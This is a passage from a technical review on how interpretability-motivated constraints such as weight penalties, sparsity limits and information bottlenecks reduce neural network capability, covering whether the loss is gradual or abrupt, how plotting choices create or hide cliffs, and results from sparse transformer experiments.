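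### Forgetting digits

The most direct evidence from nonlinear networks comes from Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then raised the squared-weight penalty in small steps, retraining from the previous weights each time. The prediction loss rose in five pronounced jumps, with smaller ones visible at a finer scale. At each of the five pronounced jumps, the network lost the ability to recognize particular digits.

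The jumps don't seem to be accidents of a single run. Three networks with different initial weights produced identical curves, and raising the learning rate tenfold did not move the transitions. But the procedure only tightened the constraint, starting from a trained network, so by the reasoning above the transitions probably show where networks lose a feature rather than where they would have performed better without it.

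Ladewig and colleagues reanalysed these networks to see how far the linear theory explains them. It does fairly well at strong penalties, where the effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions the weights use, is similar in every layer and drops at each transition. Below about λ = 0.02, the layers diverge and the separate directions no longer appear or disappear suddenly, so Ladewig and colleagues conclude that a linear description fails there. This is a problem for a lab, which would presumably want to use weak penalties because they leave the network most of its capability.

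They also point out that limited data can blur a transition. Each training set gives a slightly different estimate of η, and so a slightly different threshold. When they averaged the feature strengths over thousands of simulated training sets, the curve was smooth near the transition. Averaging runs, though normally good practice, could therefore make sharp jumps at slightly different values of λ look like a gradual decline. Plotting the runs separately would avoid this.

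### Posterior collapse

The main example outside weight penalties comes from variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE is much like the variational information bottleneck with the input as the target. An encoder turns each input into a few noisy numbers called latents, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the input from them. The penalty measures how far the distribution of each latent departs from a fixed bell curve. Papers on VAEs usually call the penalty's multiplier β, but it plays the role of λ here because a larger value means a tighter constraint. Researchers have long known that some or all of the latents can end up carrying no information about the input, an outcome called posterior collapse.

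Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, solved the case where the encoder and the decoder are each a single linear layer. This makes two layers in all, and the latents behave much like features in a network with n = 2. Each captures one direction in the data. If ζ² is the variance along that direction and the decoder's noise has a variance of 1, their solution implies that the latent carries

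½ log₂(ζ²/λ) bits

until λ reaches ζ², and nothing after that. For ζ² = 4, this is 1 bit at λ = 1, half a bit at λ = 2, 0.08 bits at λ = 3.6 and zero at λ = 4. They also proved, for latents with a fixed amount of noise, that the fully collapsed state is never a merely local minimum. It is either the best solution or an unstable point that training can leave, so there should be no hysteresis.

Nonlinear VAEs roughly followed the same thresholds. As Wang and Ziyin raised λ on handwritten digits, the latents collapsed one by one, and the generated images became blurrier and more alike until they were all identical. They don't regard a partial collapse as a fault, because it removes weak directions that may be mostly noise. But the penalty also shrinks the directions it keeps, whereas giving the model fewer latents removes the weak directions without shrinking the strong ones.

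Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derived a threshold for full collapse that doesn't depend on the architecture. With a decoder noise variance of 1, full collapse occurs when λ exceeds the largest variance along any direction in the data. For a convolutional VAE trained on small pictures of clothing, they predicted collapse at λ = 22.15 and observed it at about that value. Their fitted curves fall to almost exactly zero at the threshold, and only the slopes are discontinuous there, although their abstract refers to a discontinuity in the penalty term. They leave the order of the transition open. Like Wu and Fischer's test for transitions, their analysis considers only small changes, so it could miss a better solution further away.

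There is reason to think that such solutions exist. Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, proved that even a tiny nonlinearity in the decoder can turn the collapsed state into a bad local minimum. For some datasets, a VAE can get stuck there even though other weights would reconstruct the training data perfectly. They argue that the risk grows with depth, much as traps appear in linear networks once n reaches 3. In their experiments, deeper autoencoders reconstructed their inputs less well even without a penalty, which suggests that the penalty is not the only cause. As with the VIBs that collapsed in training, a lab might therefore recover some of the lost information by changing the starting point or the training schedule, without loosening the constraint.

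### What carries over to interpretability constraints

The squared-weight penalty favours low rank, meaning that the network uses few independent directions, but this doesn't guarantee that the network is readable. Ladewig and colleagues note that rotating the directions in a hidden layer, and undoing the rotation in the next, changes neither the output of a linear network nor the penalty. A network with 100 hidden neurons and one surviving feature could therefore keep that feature in one neuron or spread it evenly over all 100, with the same penalty. If the feature is spread out, someone looking at neurons one at a time might miss it, though they could still find the single direction by analysing the weight matrices.

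Sparsity penalties do distinguish between them, and the same counting of powers suggests that these penalties also produce sharper drops. The simplest case is a chain with one weight in each of n layers and κ = 1. Suppose the penalty grows as the size of each weight to the power p, where p is 2 for an L2 penalty, 1 for L1 and 0 for L0. If p is no greater than n, the error just before the drop is (p/(2n − p))² of the maximum, which is smaller when p is smaller.

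| Penalty | One layer of weights | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | never drops | 100% | 25% | 11% |
| L1 | 100% | 11% | 4% | 2% |
| L0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Here 100% means that the feature has faded completely by the time the best network drops it, and 0% means that it works perfectly up to that point. With two layers of weights, an L1 penalty causes a jump, whereas an L2 penalty would let the feature fade. An L0 penalty causes a jump at any depth. Ziyin and Ueda instead raised the power of the penalty to n + 1, and the transition disappeared even at very high λ. That protects capability, but it leaves every feature faintly present, when the constraint was meant to leave fewer things to interpret.

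None of these studies tested transformers, so it is harder to say what any of this implies for them. In a transformer, each block adds its result to a running total that later blocks read, so a feature doesn't have to pass through every layer in turn. The relevant n is probably the number of weight matrices that a feature needs at the same time, not the model's depth. A feature computed by one feed-forward block needs two matrices beyond those that the rest of the model already maintains, so it might fade under a squared-weight penalty. An operation that depends on attending to a particular earlier word needs about four, two to choose the word and two to copy information from it, so it might vanish at once. This is only a guess about which abilities to watch, because transformers also rescale their activations between layers, which weakens the link between small weights and a small signal.

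The size of a drop depends on how many weights are removed at once. At a first-order transition, the prediction loss rises by exactly the penalty saved, which for L0 is λ times the number of weights removed. Losing thousands of weights one at a time would therefore look like a smooth decline. But if 500 weights form a circuit that lowers the loss by 0.5 and does nothing unless all of them are present, the best network keeps the whole circuit until λ reaches 0.001 and then loses it in one step, unless a smaller circuit can provide part of the same benefit.

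## Can the choice of axes create a cliff or hide one?

The same trained models can show a cliff or a gentle slope, depending on what their developers plot. If the horizontal axis is the penalty strength λ, capability can change abruptly even though good models exist at every complexity between those on either side of the jump. On the vertical axis, a strict score such as exact-match accuracy can make a modest decline look steeper, while an average over many tasks can hide the sudden loss of some of them.

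### Models that a penalty never selects

With a penalty, the best model at each λ is the one with the lowest total loss, L + λC, where L is the model's prediction loss and C is its complexity. Both are fixed for any one model, so its total loss plotted against λ is a straight line that starts at L and has slope C. The best achievable total is the lowest of these lines at each λ. It is continuous, and its slope at each λ is the complexity of the best model. It is also concave, meaning that it gets flatter as λ rises, because a line can become the lowest only if it is less steep than the one it replaces.

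A jump happens where two lines cross. The two models have the same total loss at that λ, so

L₂ − L₁ = λ · (C₁ − C₂)

and the rise in prediction loss equals λ times the drop in complexity. Nothing in this equation limits how far apart the two models can be. Suppose a lab can train only three models:

| Model | C | L | Total at λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
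| Large | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Medium | 6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small | 2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The large model is best below λ = 0.25 and the small one is best above it. The medium model beats the small one only when λ is below 0.125, and beats the large one only when λ is above 0.375, so it is not the best at any λ. A developer who sweeps λ therefore sees the loss jump from 1.0 to 3.0 at λ = 0.25, while one who sets a budget of K = 6 gets the medium model, with a loss of 2.5.

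The medium model's complexity is halfway between the other two, so a penalty would select it only if its loss were below their midpoint of 2.0. If its loss were 1.8, for example, the sweep would have two smaller jumps, at λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3. The frontier is the set of best achievable pairs of complexity and loss, and a model that lies above the straight line between its neighbours makes a dent in the frontier.

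Seoane and Solé (2015), in *Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions*, worked out how the shape of a frontier determines what happens as the weighting between two goals changes. Sweeping a budget follows the frontier, so the results can look quite different from those of sweeping the weighting.

| Shape of the frontier | Sweep over λ | Sweep over K |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, with each cut costing more than the last | Gradual decline | Gradual decline |
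| Sharp corner | One model stays best over a range of λ, with a kink at each end | Kink at the corner |
| Dent | Jump from one side to the other | Continuous decline through the dent |
| Straight stretch | Jump from one end to the other, with every point tied at one λ | Steady decline |

The jumps in deep linear networks under a squared-weight penalty are of the dented kind. Ladewig and colleagues trace them to crossings in the total loss, as in the three-model example. For the feature of strength 0.95 in a network with three layers of weights, the best sum of squared weights falls from 1.83 to zero at the jump. If the developer instead caps the sum of squares at K, each layer gets K/3, and the error is (0.95 − (K/3)^1.5)² until the budget is large enough to learn the feature fully. The error then changes smoothly with K. A budget of K = 1.0 gives an error of 64% of the maximum, which the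 best penalized network does not have at any λ.

Budgets don't remove every cliff. If a circuit works only when complete, and the model has no less useful weights to remove, cutting the budget by one weight destroys the circuit. That drop is in the frontier itself, so no choice of horizontal axis will smooth it out.

With an L0 penalty, the best solution can only change in steps as the penalty weight λ varies. *On optimal solutions of the constrained ℓ0 regularization and its penalty problem* (Zhang and Li, 2016) proves this for sparse linear regression, where the model is a weighted sum of inputs. The best solutions stay the same over an interval of λ, then switch at a critical value, and the number of switches is at most the number of independent inputs. A plot of loss against λ therefore has steps, even if a budget on the number of nonzero weights could have produced useful models between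 them.

### Labels that leave no doubt

The information bottleneck gives an extreme case when the input determines the label completely, as in most image datasets, where each picture has one label. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) showed that the frontier is then a straight line followed by a flat one.

Specifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.32 bits. An encoder that reports the digit half the time and otherwise sends a blank retains 1.66 bits about the image, all of them about the digit. Changing how often it sends a blank gives every value from 0 to 3.32 bits. No encoder can retain more about the digit at any of these values, because a code can't hold more bits about the digit than about the image. Beyond 3.32 bits the frontier is flat, since there is nothing more to learn about the digit.

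On the sloping part, each bit kept adds one bit of prediction. The best encoder therefore keeps all 3.32 bits if λ, the penalty per bit, is below 1, and none if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, which is also β = 1, every point on the line scores equally well. A sweep over β therefore jumps from 0 to 3.32 bits, even though there is a good solution for a budget of 1.66 bits.

Kolchinsky and colleagues show that with a little label noise, the best encoders still stay close to the corner where the line meets the flat part. Wu and Fischer predicted nine transitions on CIFAR10, but that number depended on the heavy label noise they had added, and the theory predicts only one transition with clean labels.

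In practice, the sweep found almost nothing between the extremes. Kolchinsky and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with a bottleneck of two noisy neurons. Across all the penalties they tried, the networks reached only three points on the frontier: about 11.5 bits about the image, the 3.3 bits that specify the digit, or nothing. The collapse to nothing came at λ ≈ 0.45 instead of 1, probably because of approximations in the objective and the training.

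They recovered the missing solutions by penalizing the square of the information retained. Each additional bit adds a larger penalty than the last, and on the sloping part of the frontier the best encoder retains 1/(2λ) bits, so each λ selects a different point. As λ rose, the networks merged the ten digits into six groups, then three, then one. But the groups had no obvious meaning. One network kept 1 and 7 separate and put the other eight digits together, while others trained at the same λ chose different groupings. A lab that uses this method to avoid a cliff might lose capability smoothly without getting representations that are any easier to interpret.

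### Dents in measured frontiers

In *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks*, Tegmark and Wu (2019) computed frontiers for sorting images from two classes into a small number of groups. They measured complexity by the entropy of the groups, which depends on how many there are and how evenly the images fall into them. All four frontiers had dents.

The dents come from the entropy added by starting a new group. If the new group contains a small share ε of the images, the entropy rises by roughly ε log(1/ε), while the information about the class rises only in proportion to ε. Smaller groups therefore add more entropy per unit of information, so a penalty on entropy never produces a very small one. Instead, a new group appears at full size in one step, once the information it adds outweighs the penalty.

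Tegmark and Wu estimated that CIFAR10 images of cats and dogs hold 0.70 bits of information about the species. Sorting the images into five groups retains 99% of that, and sorting them into two retains 0.57 bits. The two groups are nearly equal in size, so their entropy is about one bit. A penalty on entropy therefore merges them at λ ≈ 0.57, and all 0.57 bits are lost at once. An entropy budget of half a bit would still allow two groups of unequal size, which retain some information.

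A finer sweep over λ does not help with such a frontier. On a simple example with an exact solution, Tegmark and Wu ran a standard penalty method with 20,000 closely spaced values of λ and found only six points on the frontier. They found the whole frontier by searching over the groupings directly.

### Training to a budget

Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, found a gap of this kind in ResNet18, a standard image network, trained with an L0 penalty. Each gate in their version switches a whole group of weights on or off. As they raised the penalty coefficient λ through several orders of magnitude, more than 80% of the gates stayed open, and then the share fell abruptly to less than 40%. Someone who saw only those runs might conclude that the network cannot work with 60% of its gates open.

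They then set the target density directly and adjusted λ automatically during training. λ rises after each step while the network has too many open gates, and resets to zero once the network meets the target, so that training can focus on the prediction loss. This method reliably produced the intended density, including densities that the penalty had skipped, and the networks' accuracy remained competitive. Workable models therefore existed in the gap, but the experiment does not show whether the gap came from a dent in the frontier or from the way the penalized networks trained.

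Adjusting λ automatically can fail to settle on a solution when the frontier has a dent. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which the loss is cos x and the complexity is sin x, for x between 0° and 90°. The frontier is a quarter-circle that curves the wrong way along its entire length, so the solution is x = 90° for any λ below 1 and x = 0° for any λ above 1. If λ starts low, the method raises it until the solution flips to x = 0°, then lowers it until the solution flips back. The basic version of the method never settles. With enough damping on the changes in λ, the method found the correct answer at all eight budgets they tested.

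Missing the target can reduce accuracy. In another of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 values of λ, spread over six orders of magnitude, produced an average of 70%. The closest value that met the requirement overshot it and gave 74% accuracy, while the method with an adjustable λ reached 84%. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might have found a suitable λ. In a separate test, finding a λ that left half the weights at zero took seven runs. The budgeted method can do this in one run, which takes under 2% longer than a penalized run.

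A lab that finds a cliff in λ should therefore plot the same runs against the complexity they reached. If no runs fall between complexities of 10 and 2, the lab has not measured that part of the frontier, and a few runs with complexity budgets in that range can fill it in. In the three-model example, one run at K = 6 would show that three-quarters of the capability loss comes from cutting complexity from 10 to 6.

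### Scores that exaggerate a decline

Exact-match accuracy counts an answer as correct only if every token in it is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an n-token answer right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
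| 85% | 20% | 0.03% |

When accuracy per token falls from 95% to 85%, exact-match accuracy on a ten-token answer falls from 60% to 20%. On fifty-token answers, exact-match accuracy has already collapsed almost completely by the time accuracy per token falls to 95%. Developers who tested both lengths would place the cliff at two different levels of the constraint, though the model doesn't change abruptly at either.

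The fall in exact-match accuracy still matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a user who needs working programs has lost most of what the model could do. But the calculation helps a lab anticipate the fall, because accuracy per token declines steadily and the lab can extrapolate it to work out when longer answers will start to fail.

Researchers first had this argument about what happens as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolating from small models could not predict such abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these leaps came from the scoring. They argue, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make abilities seem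 to emerge, whereas linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change.

Their explanation covers only some cases. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested it on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Besides accuracy, it measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices. Guessing evenly among four choices gives a Brier score of 0.75. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the model's loss on general text had dropped below a certain point. The continuous measures therefore did not remove the kink where scores stop sitting at chance and start to improve. It is harder to tell whether there was also a jump, because the trained models provide only a limited number of points on the curve.

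*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a different kind of abruptness by repeating the same training with different random seeds. Models trained to add numbers fell into two clusters when tested on longer sums, one much better than the other. The clusters remained when the models were scored on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token. Averaging over seeds would hide the split. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 10%, and tightening a constraint raises the share of failures from one in ten to nine in ten. The average declines smoothly from 82% to 18%, but no model scores between 10% and 90%.

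By November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cited sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in losses on individual examples and in models' internal representations, but it still left open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanism. To tell these changes from others, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score where possible, scoring easy and hard questions separately, varying the prompts, and looking for internal measurements that change before the visible jump.

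A score with a threshold can also hide a decline. On a question with two choices, a model answers correctly as long as it gives the right one a probability above 50%. If a constraint lowers that probability from 90% to 55%, accuracy on the question doesn't change, but the prediction loss rises from 0.11 to 0.60. A further small drop, to below 50%, makes the answer wrong. When many questions are close to the threshold at the same time, accuracy stays level and then drops, but a lab tracking the loss would have seen the decline earlier.

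### Averages that hide a loss

Plotting the average prediction loss avoids these thresholds, but the curve can be smooth even when individual skills disappear all at once. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a language model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that models learn the most frequently used ones first. If the frequencies follow a power law, the average loss does too, and it looks smooth even though the model gains each skill suddenly.

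To see how much an average can hide, suppose the second skill on the list comes up a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and the k-th 1/k² as often. A model incurs an extra loss of 1 each time it needs a skill it lacks.

| Most-used skills kept | Average loss from the missing ones |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

When a model goes from 1,000 skills to 100, its average loss rises by about 0.005. Differences between training runs could easily be larger than that.

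Now suppose that each skill needs the same number of weights and works only when all of them are present. An L0 penalty then removes each skill in a single jump when the penalty on its weights exceeds how much the skill lowers the average loss. Raising λ by a factor of 100 leaves a tenth as many skills and multiplies the loss from the missing ones by about ten. On a plot of average loss against λ, these jumps look like a smooth curve until only a few common skills remain. The handwritten-digit networks that lost particular digits under a squared-weight penalty showed visible jumps partly because they had only ten classes, all about equally common, so losing one affected about a tenth of the test.

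Michaud and colleagues' theory describes what models gain as they grow, so applying it in reverse to constraints is an extrapolation. The evidence for the theory is also incomplete: they confirmed it on artificial datasets, but in real language models they found only tentatively that the skills they could identify have roughly the predicted frequencies. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The better-supported prediction, about model size, is probably the relevant one for interpretability constraints, because they limit what a model can hold more than how long it trains. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same idea to models short of data, assuming that the number of learned skills determines the loss whether the limit is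 size or data. A constraint on the weights could act as a third such limit.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) gives more direct evidence that averages hide sudden changes during training. It split the change in each example's loss into contributions from different directions in the space of weights, then grouped the examples whose contributions moved together. Some groups matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Their contributions changed suddenly, although the ordinary loss on the same examples fell smoothly.

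Some groups also moved in opposite directions. When the model improved on noun phrases that rename the noun before them (as in "my brother, a plumber"), it got worse on similar-looking phrases such as items in a list, though the improvements were generally larger. An average over both would show only the net change. If the same thing happens as a constraint tightens, one skill could collapse while another improves slightly on many more examples, and the average might barely change.

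Scoring skills separately helps, but the results depend on how well the skills are divided. In that study, plain loss curves for groups of examples showed almost no breakthroughs except very early in training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that a sudden change on one task can't show whether the model acquired one reusable computation or parts of several. A benchmark labelled "arithmetic" might cover carrying, copying digits and stopping at the right point, and a constraint could remove one of those skills while the overall score falls by only a third.

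### What a sweep has to report

For each run, developers should report λ (or the budget K) together with the complexity that the model actually reached. Without the second number, readers can't distinguish a steep frontier from a range of complexities that the penalty skipped. Because of hysteresis, developers should also record whether they trained each model from scratch or started from one trained under a looser or tighter constraint.

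The vertical axis should show average loss on held-out text, which allows comparison between runs and with ordinary models, alongside scores for individual skills, continuous where possible. Rare skills need separate tests because losing one barely changes the average. If a model needs a skill on one token in 100,000, and losing it adds 5 to the loss on that token, the average rises by only 0.00005. The list of skills should be fixed before the sweep begins, since someone who looks through hundreds of benchmarks afterward can easily find one that drops sharply.

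The last requirement is several seeds at each level of the constraint, with the results plotted separately. Three seeds are common but often too few. If a constraint makes one run in five collapse, an experiment with three seeds will miss the collapse 51% of the time, and one with ten will miss it 11% of the time. If the budget doesn't allow ten seeds at every level, the extra runs are best spent at the levels on either side of the largest change.

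## What happens to language models as their weights and activations are made sparser?

In the experiments published so far, the average prediction loss of a sparse language model rises gradually as the constraint tightens. There are two exceptions. Under an L0 penalty, training can drive every weight to zero at once. In one set of models, accuracy on a science benchmark fell by about twenty points once any constraint was applied, then hardly changed as it tightened. All the models are small, and none of the sweeps tightened the constraint until the model stopped working.

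### Training a weight-sparse transformer

Gao and colleagues trained transformers to predict Python code, setting all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero after every training step. Only about 1 in 1,000 weights are nonzero in the sparsest models.

Each training step computes an update for every weight, including those set to zero. A zero weight becomes nonzero again if that single update makes it larger than the smallest weight the matrix would otherwise keep. This becomes harder as the surviving weights grow, so the network may never recover a useful connection that it lost early. Gao and colleagues think their method could search the possible patterns of connections more efficiently.

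Training starts with a dense network and gradually removes weights, which is known as annealing. The number of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Gao and colleagues found that annealing helps only if the learning rate increases in proportion to 1/√L0, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights. A model with a hundredth of the nonzero weights gets a learning rate ten times as high.

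Interpretability is measured by the number of connections in the smallest circuit, or part of the model, found that can do a task alone, averaged over 20 tasks. In each task, the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. During the search for a circuit, everything outside it is frozen at its average activation. The circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15 on the task, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

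Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had the same loss on Python code, and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. One sparse model's circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type of mark to the end of the string. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results on tasks in ordinary English but disputes whether the circuits show how the whole model works.

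### At most five points on each curve

Gao and colleagues' main chart plots prediction loss against circuit size for models with 14.8, 7.4, 3.7, 1.9 and 0.9 million nonzero weights. The total number of weights, including zeros, ranges from 7.4 million to 1.9 billion. The curve for each total size therefore has at most five points, and the curve for the smallest size has at most four, because a model can't have more nonzero weights than total weights.

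Along each curve, models with fewer nonzero weights have a higher loss and smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and mention no break in it. Neighbouring points are a factor of two apart, so the chart cannot show whether the loss rises evenly between them. But the loss axis runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.3, so any break between two plotted models cannot be much larger than 0.4.

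Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both capability and interpretability. Capability improves partly because a nonzero weight carries information in its position as well as its value. Specifying which 1.9 million connections to keep takes about 3.2 bits per connection when there are 7.4 million to choose from and about 11.4 bits when there are 1.9 billion, so the wider model can express more with the same number of nonzero weights. Each neuron also has fewer connections for a person to trace.

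Gao and colleagues also compared losses token by token, which can reveal the disappearance of individual skills that an average loss would hide. The correlation between a sparse model's losses and a dense model's was 0.93, compared with 0.94 between two dense models trained from different random seeds. This is fairly good evidence that sparsity did not remove whole areas of ability while leaving others intact, but the correlation would barely change if only rare skills were lost.

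### A penalty that removes every weight

Gao and colleagues found something like a cliff when they replaced the budget with a penalty. On a toy language task, they tried the random gates that Louizos and colleagues designed for L0 penalties. When the penalty was strong, training often closed every gate. No signal could then pass through the network, so there was no gradient to train on and the model stopped learning.

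Capping how far the penalty could push weights toward zero prevented the collapse, because some weights always remained. The penalized models then worked, but at every level of sparsity their loss was slightly higher than that of models trained with a fixed number of nonzero weights. The collapse therefore came from the training method, much like the trap at zero in deep linear networks, and not from language models needing more weights than the penalty allowed. Keeping a fixed number of the largest weights avoids the trap because there is always something left to train.

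### The cost in compute

Comparing a sparse model with a dense one at the same loss leaves out the compute needed to reach that loss. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of similar capability. A lab with a fixed amount of compute would have to accept a much less capable model as soon as it adopted this method, even if the trade-off between capability and interpretability is smooth after that.

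Much of the inefficiency of sparse models comes from hardware. Modern AI chips multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits built for dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the general-purpose circuits can do about 60 trillion. Training also has to compute updates for every weight at zero, in case it should become nonzero again. Better software could recover some of this lost efficiency, but Gao and colleagues argue that even custom chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because each weight needs its own wiring. They expect models trained this way will probably never match the most capable ones.

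One way to preserve a dense model's capability is to leave it unchanged and train a separate sparse model to imitate it layer by layer, with small "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In two early tests, changing a feature in the sparse model and carrying the change across a bridge shifted the dense model's output in the expected direction, though less strongly in one test.

### Limiting the number of active neurons

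In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran the most systematic sweep of activation sparsity. They trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. Each feed-forward block keeps its K largest activations and sets the others to zero. Attention has no such limit.

The grid has seven widths and five settings of K. The width multiplier M, which runs from 1 to 64 in doublings, gives the number of neurons in each block as a multiple of 256. K is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. Loss fell with every increase in width or in the share of active neurons, and Korznikov and colleagues summarized the results with the formula

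loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

which explains 94.4% of the variation in loss (R² = 0.944). At a fixed width, the formula gives the following costs for reducing K from 64.

| K | Increase in loss | Width needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.0% | 1.3 times |
| 16 | 2.1% | 1.7 times |
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.3 times |

Given the uncertainty in the exponent of K, the last increase is between 2.7% and 3.8%, which is small for an eightfold cut in the number of active neurons. But the cut starts from K = 64, which is already sparse for a wide model. Korznikov and colleagues' main model, with M = 32 and K = 8, has the same loss as a dense model with M = 4. The model limited to eight active neurons therefore needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model to reach the same loss.

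The formula is a power law, so it is smooth even if the data contain a cliff. Any abrupt change would appear only in the formula's errors, which are not negligible. For the main model, the formula predicts a loss of 1.441, but the measured loss was 1.466. The difference of 0.025 is more than half the increase the formula predicts from K = 64 to K = 8 at that width.

Korznikov and colleagues also point out that the 35 losses are close to the product of one factor for width and one for K. Their figures imply that the typical departure from such a product is between 1% and 2% of the loss, which is comparable to the change of about 1% from halving K. All 35 models share one random seed, so the results can't show whether the departures are noise or a real steepening at some settings.

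### A sweep in which each cut adds more loss than the last

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied a similar limit to the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, in all but the last two layers. They trained on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They tested different values of K on a model with eight layers and a hidden state of 1,024 numbers.

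They report perplexity, the exponential of the prediction loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 15 tokens. The table shows their figures converted to loss.

| K | Perplexity | Loss | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 14.67 | 2.686 | |
| 512 | 15.81 | 2.761 | 0.075 |
| 256 | 15.89 | 2.766 | 0.005 |
| 128 | 15.91 | 2.767 | 0.001 |
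| 64 | 16.13 | 2.781 | 0.014 |
| 32 | 16.55 | 2.806 | 0.026 |
| 16 | 17.32 | 2.852 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 18.75 | 2.931 | 0.079 |

Between K = 128 and K = 512, the limit hardly affects the loss. Below K = 128, each halving of K adds nearly twice as much loss as the one before. Performance declines gradually, but the decline is steepest at the smallest values of K tested. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by 5.4%, compared with 3.2% according to Korznikov and colleagues' formula.

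In the first row of the sweep, adding a limit of K = 512 active units raises the loss by 0.075, which is odd because tightening the limit from 512 to 64 raises it by only another 0.020. The method probably changes more than the number of active units. The definition of the limit allows for an activation function such as ReLU, which would set every negative number in the hidden state to zero however large K is. If the method uses one, the first increase comes from switching to a different kind of layer, and a lab would see all of that increase even at the loosest setting.

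### Depth makes the constraint more expensive

Takahashi and colleagues also compared dense models with models limited to K = 64 at three depths. These are the results for a hidden state of 1,024 numbers.

| Layers | Dense perplexity | Perplexity at K = 64 | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 0.24 |

The differences are almost the same at twice the width, at 0.09, 0.17 and 0.22. The limit applies to all but the last two layers, so a model with 24 layers has 22 constrained layers and a model with eight has six. The dense models improve a lot as they get deeper, and the constrained models improve much less.

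Tests on small models can therefore understate how much a constraint raises the loss in deeper ones. A team that measured an increase in loss of 0.09 on the eight-layer model and assumed the same for 24 layers would underestimate the increase by more than half. These results don't show that the loss would jump in a deeper model, but the same value of K is evidently a tighter constraint there.

Perplexity also depends on which layers are constrained. In the eight-layer model, it is 16.13 with two layers left free, 17.06 with one, and 19.40 with none. Extending the constraint to the last layer raises the loss by 0.13, almost as much as cutting K from 64 to 8 in the other layers.

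### Benchmark scores that fell all at once

Takahashi and colleagues compared constrained and dense models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. At all six combinations of depth and width, the constrained model scored between 19 and 31 points lower. In the largest model, accuracy fell from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. These results don't support their conclusion that the constraint does not materially reduce performance and that accuracy stays "largely on par" with the dense models.

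Accuracy on ARC-Easy looks more like a cliff across K than the loss does. The dense eight-layer model scores 50%, compared with 31% at K = 512 and 32% at K = 16. Almost all of the drop seems to happen when the constraint is first introduced, while the loss rises by only 0.075.

Some of these scores were probably copied into the table incorrectly, because the row for K = 128 has exactly the same accuracy as the dense model on all six benchmarks, and the row for K = 8 exactly matches the one for K = 64. In some results, a constrained model also scores higher than the dense one. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the eight-layer constrained model with K = 64 scores 30%, compared with 24% for the dense model. These mixed results could come from a real change in what the model can do or from a flaw in the tests.

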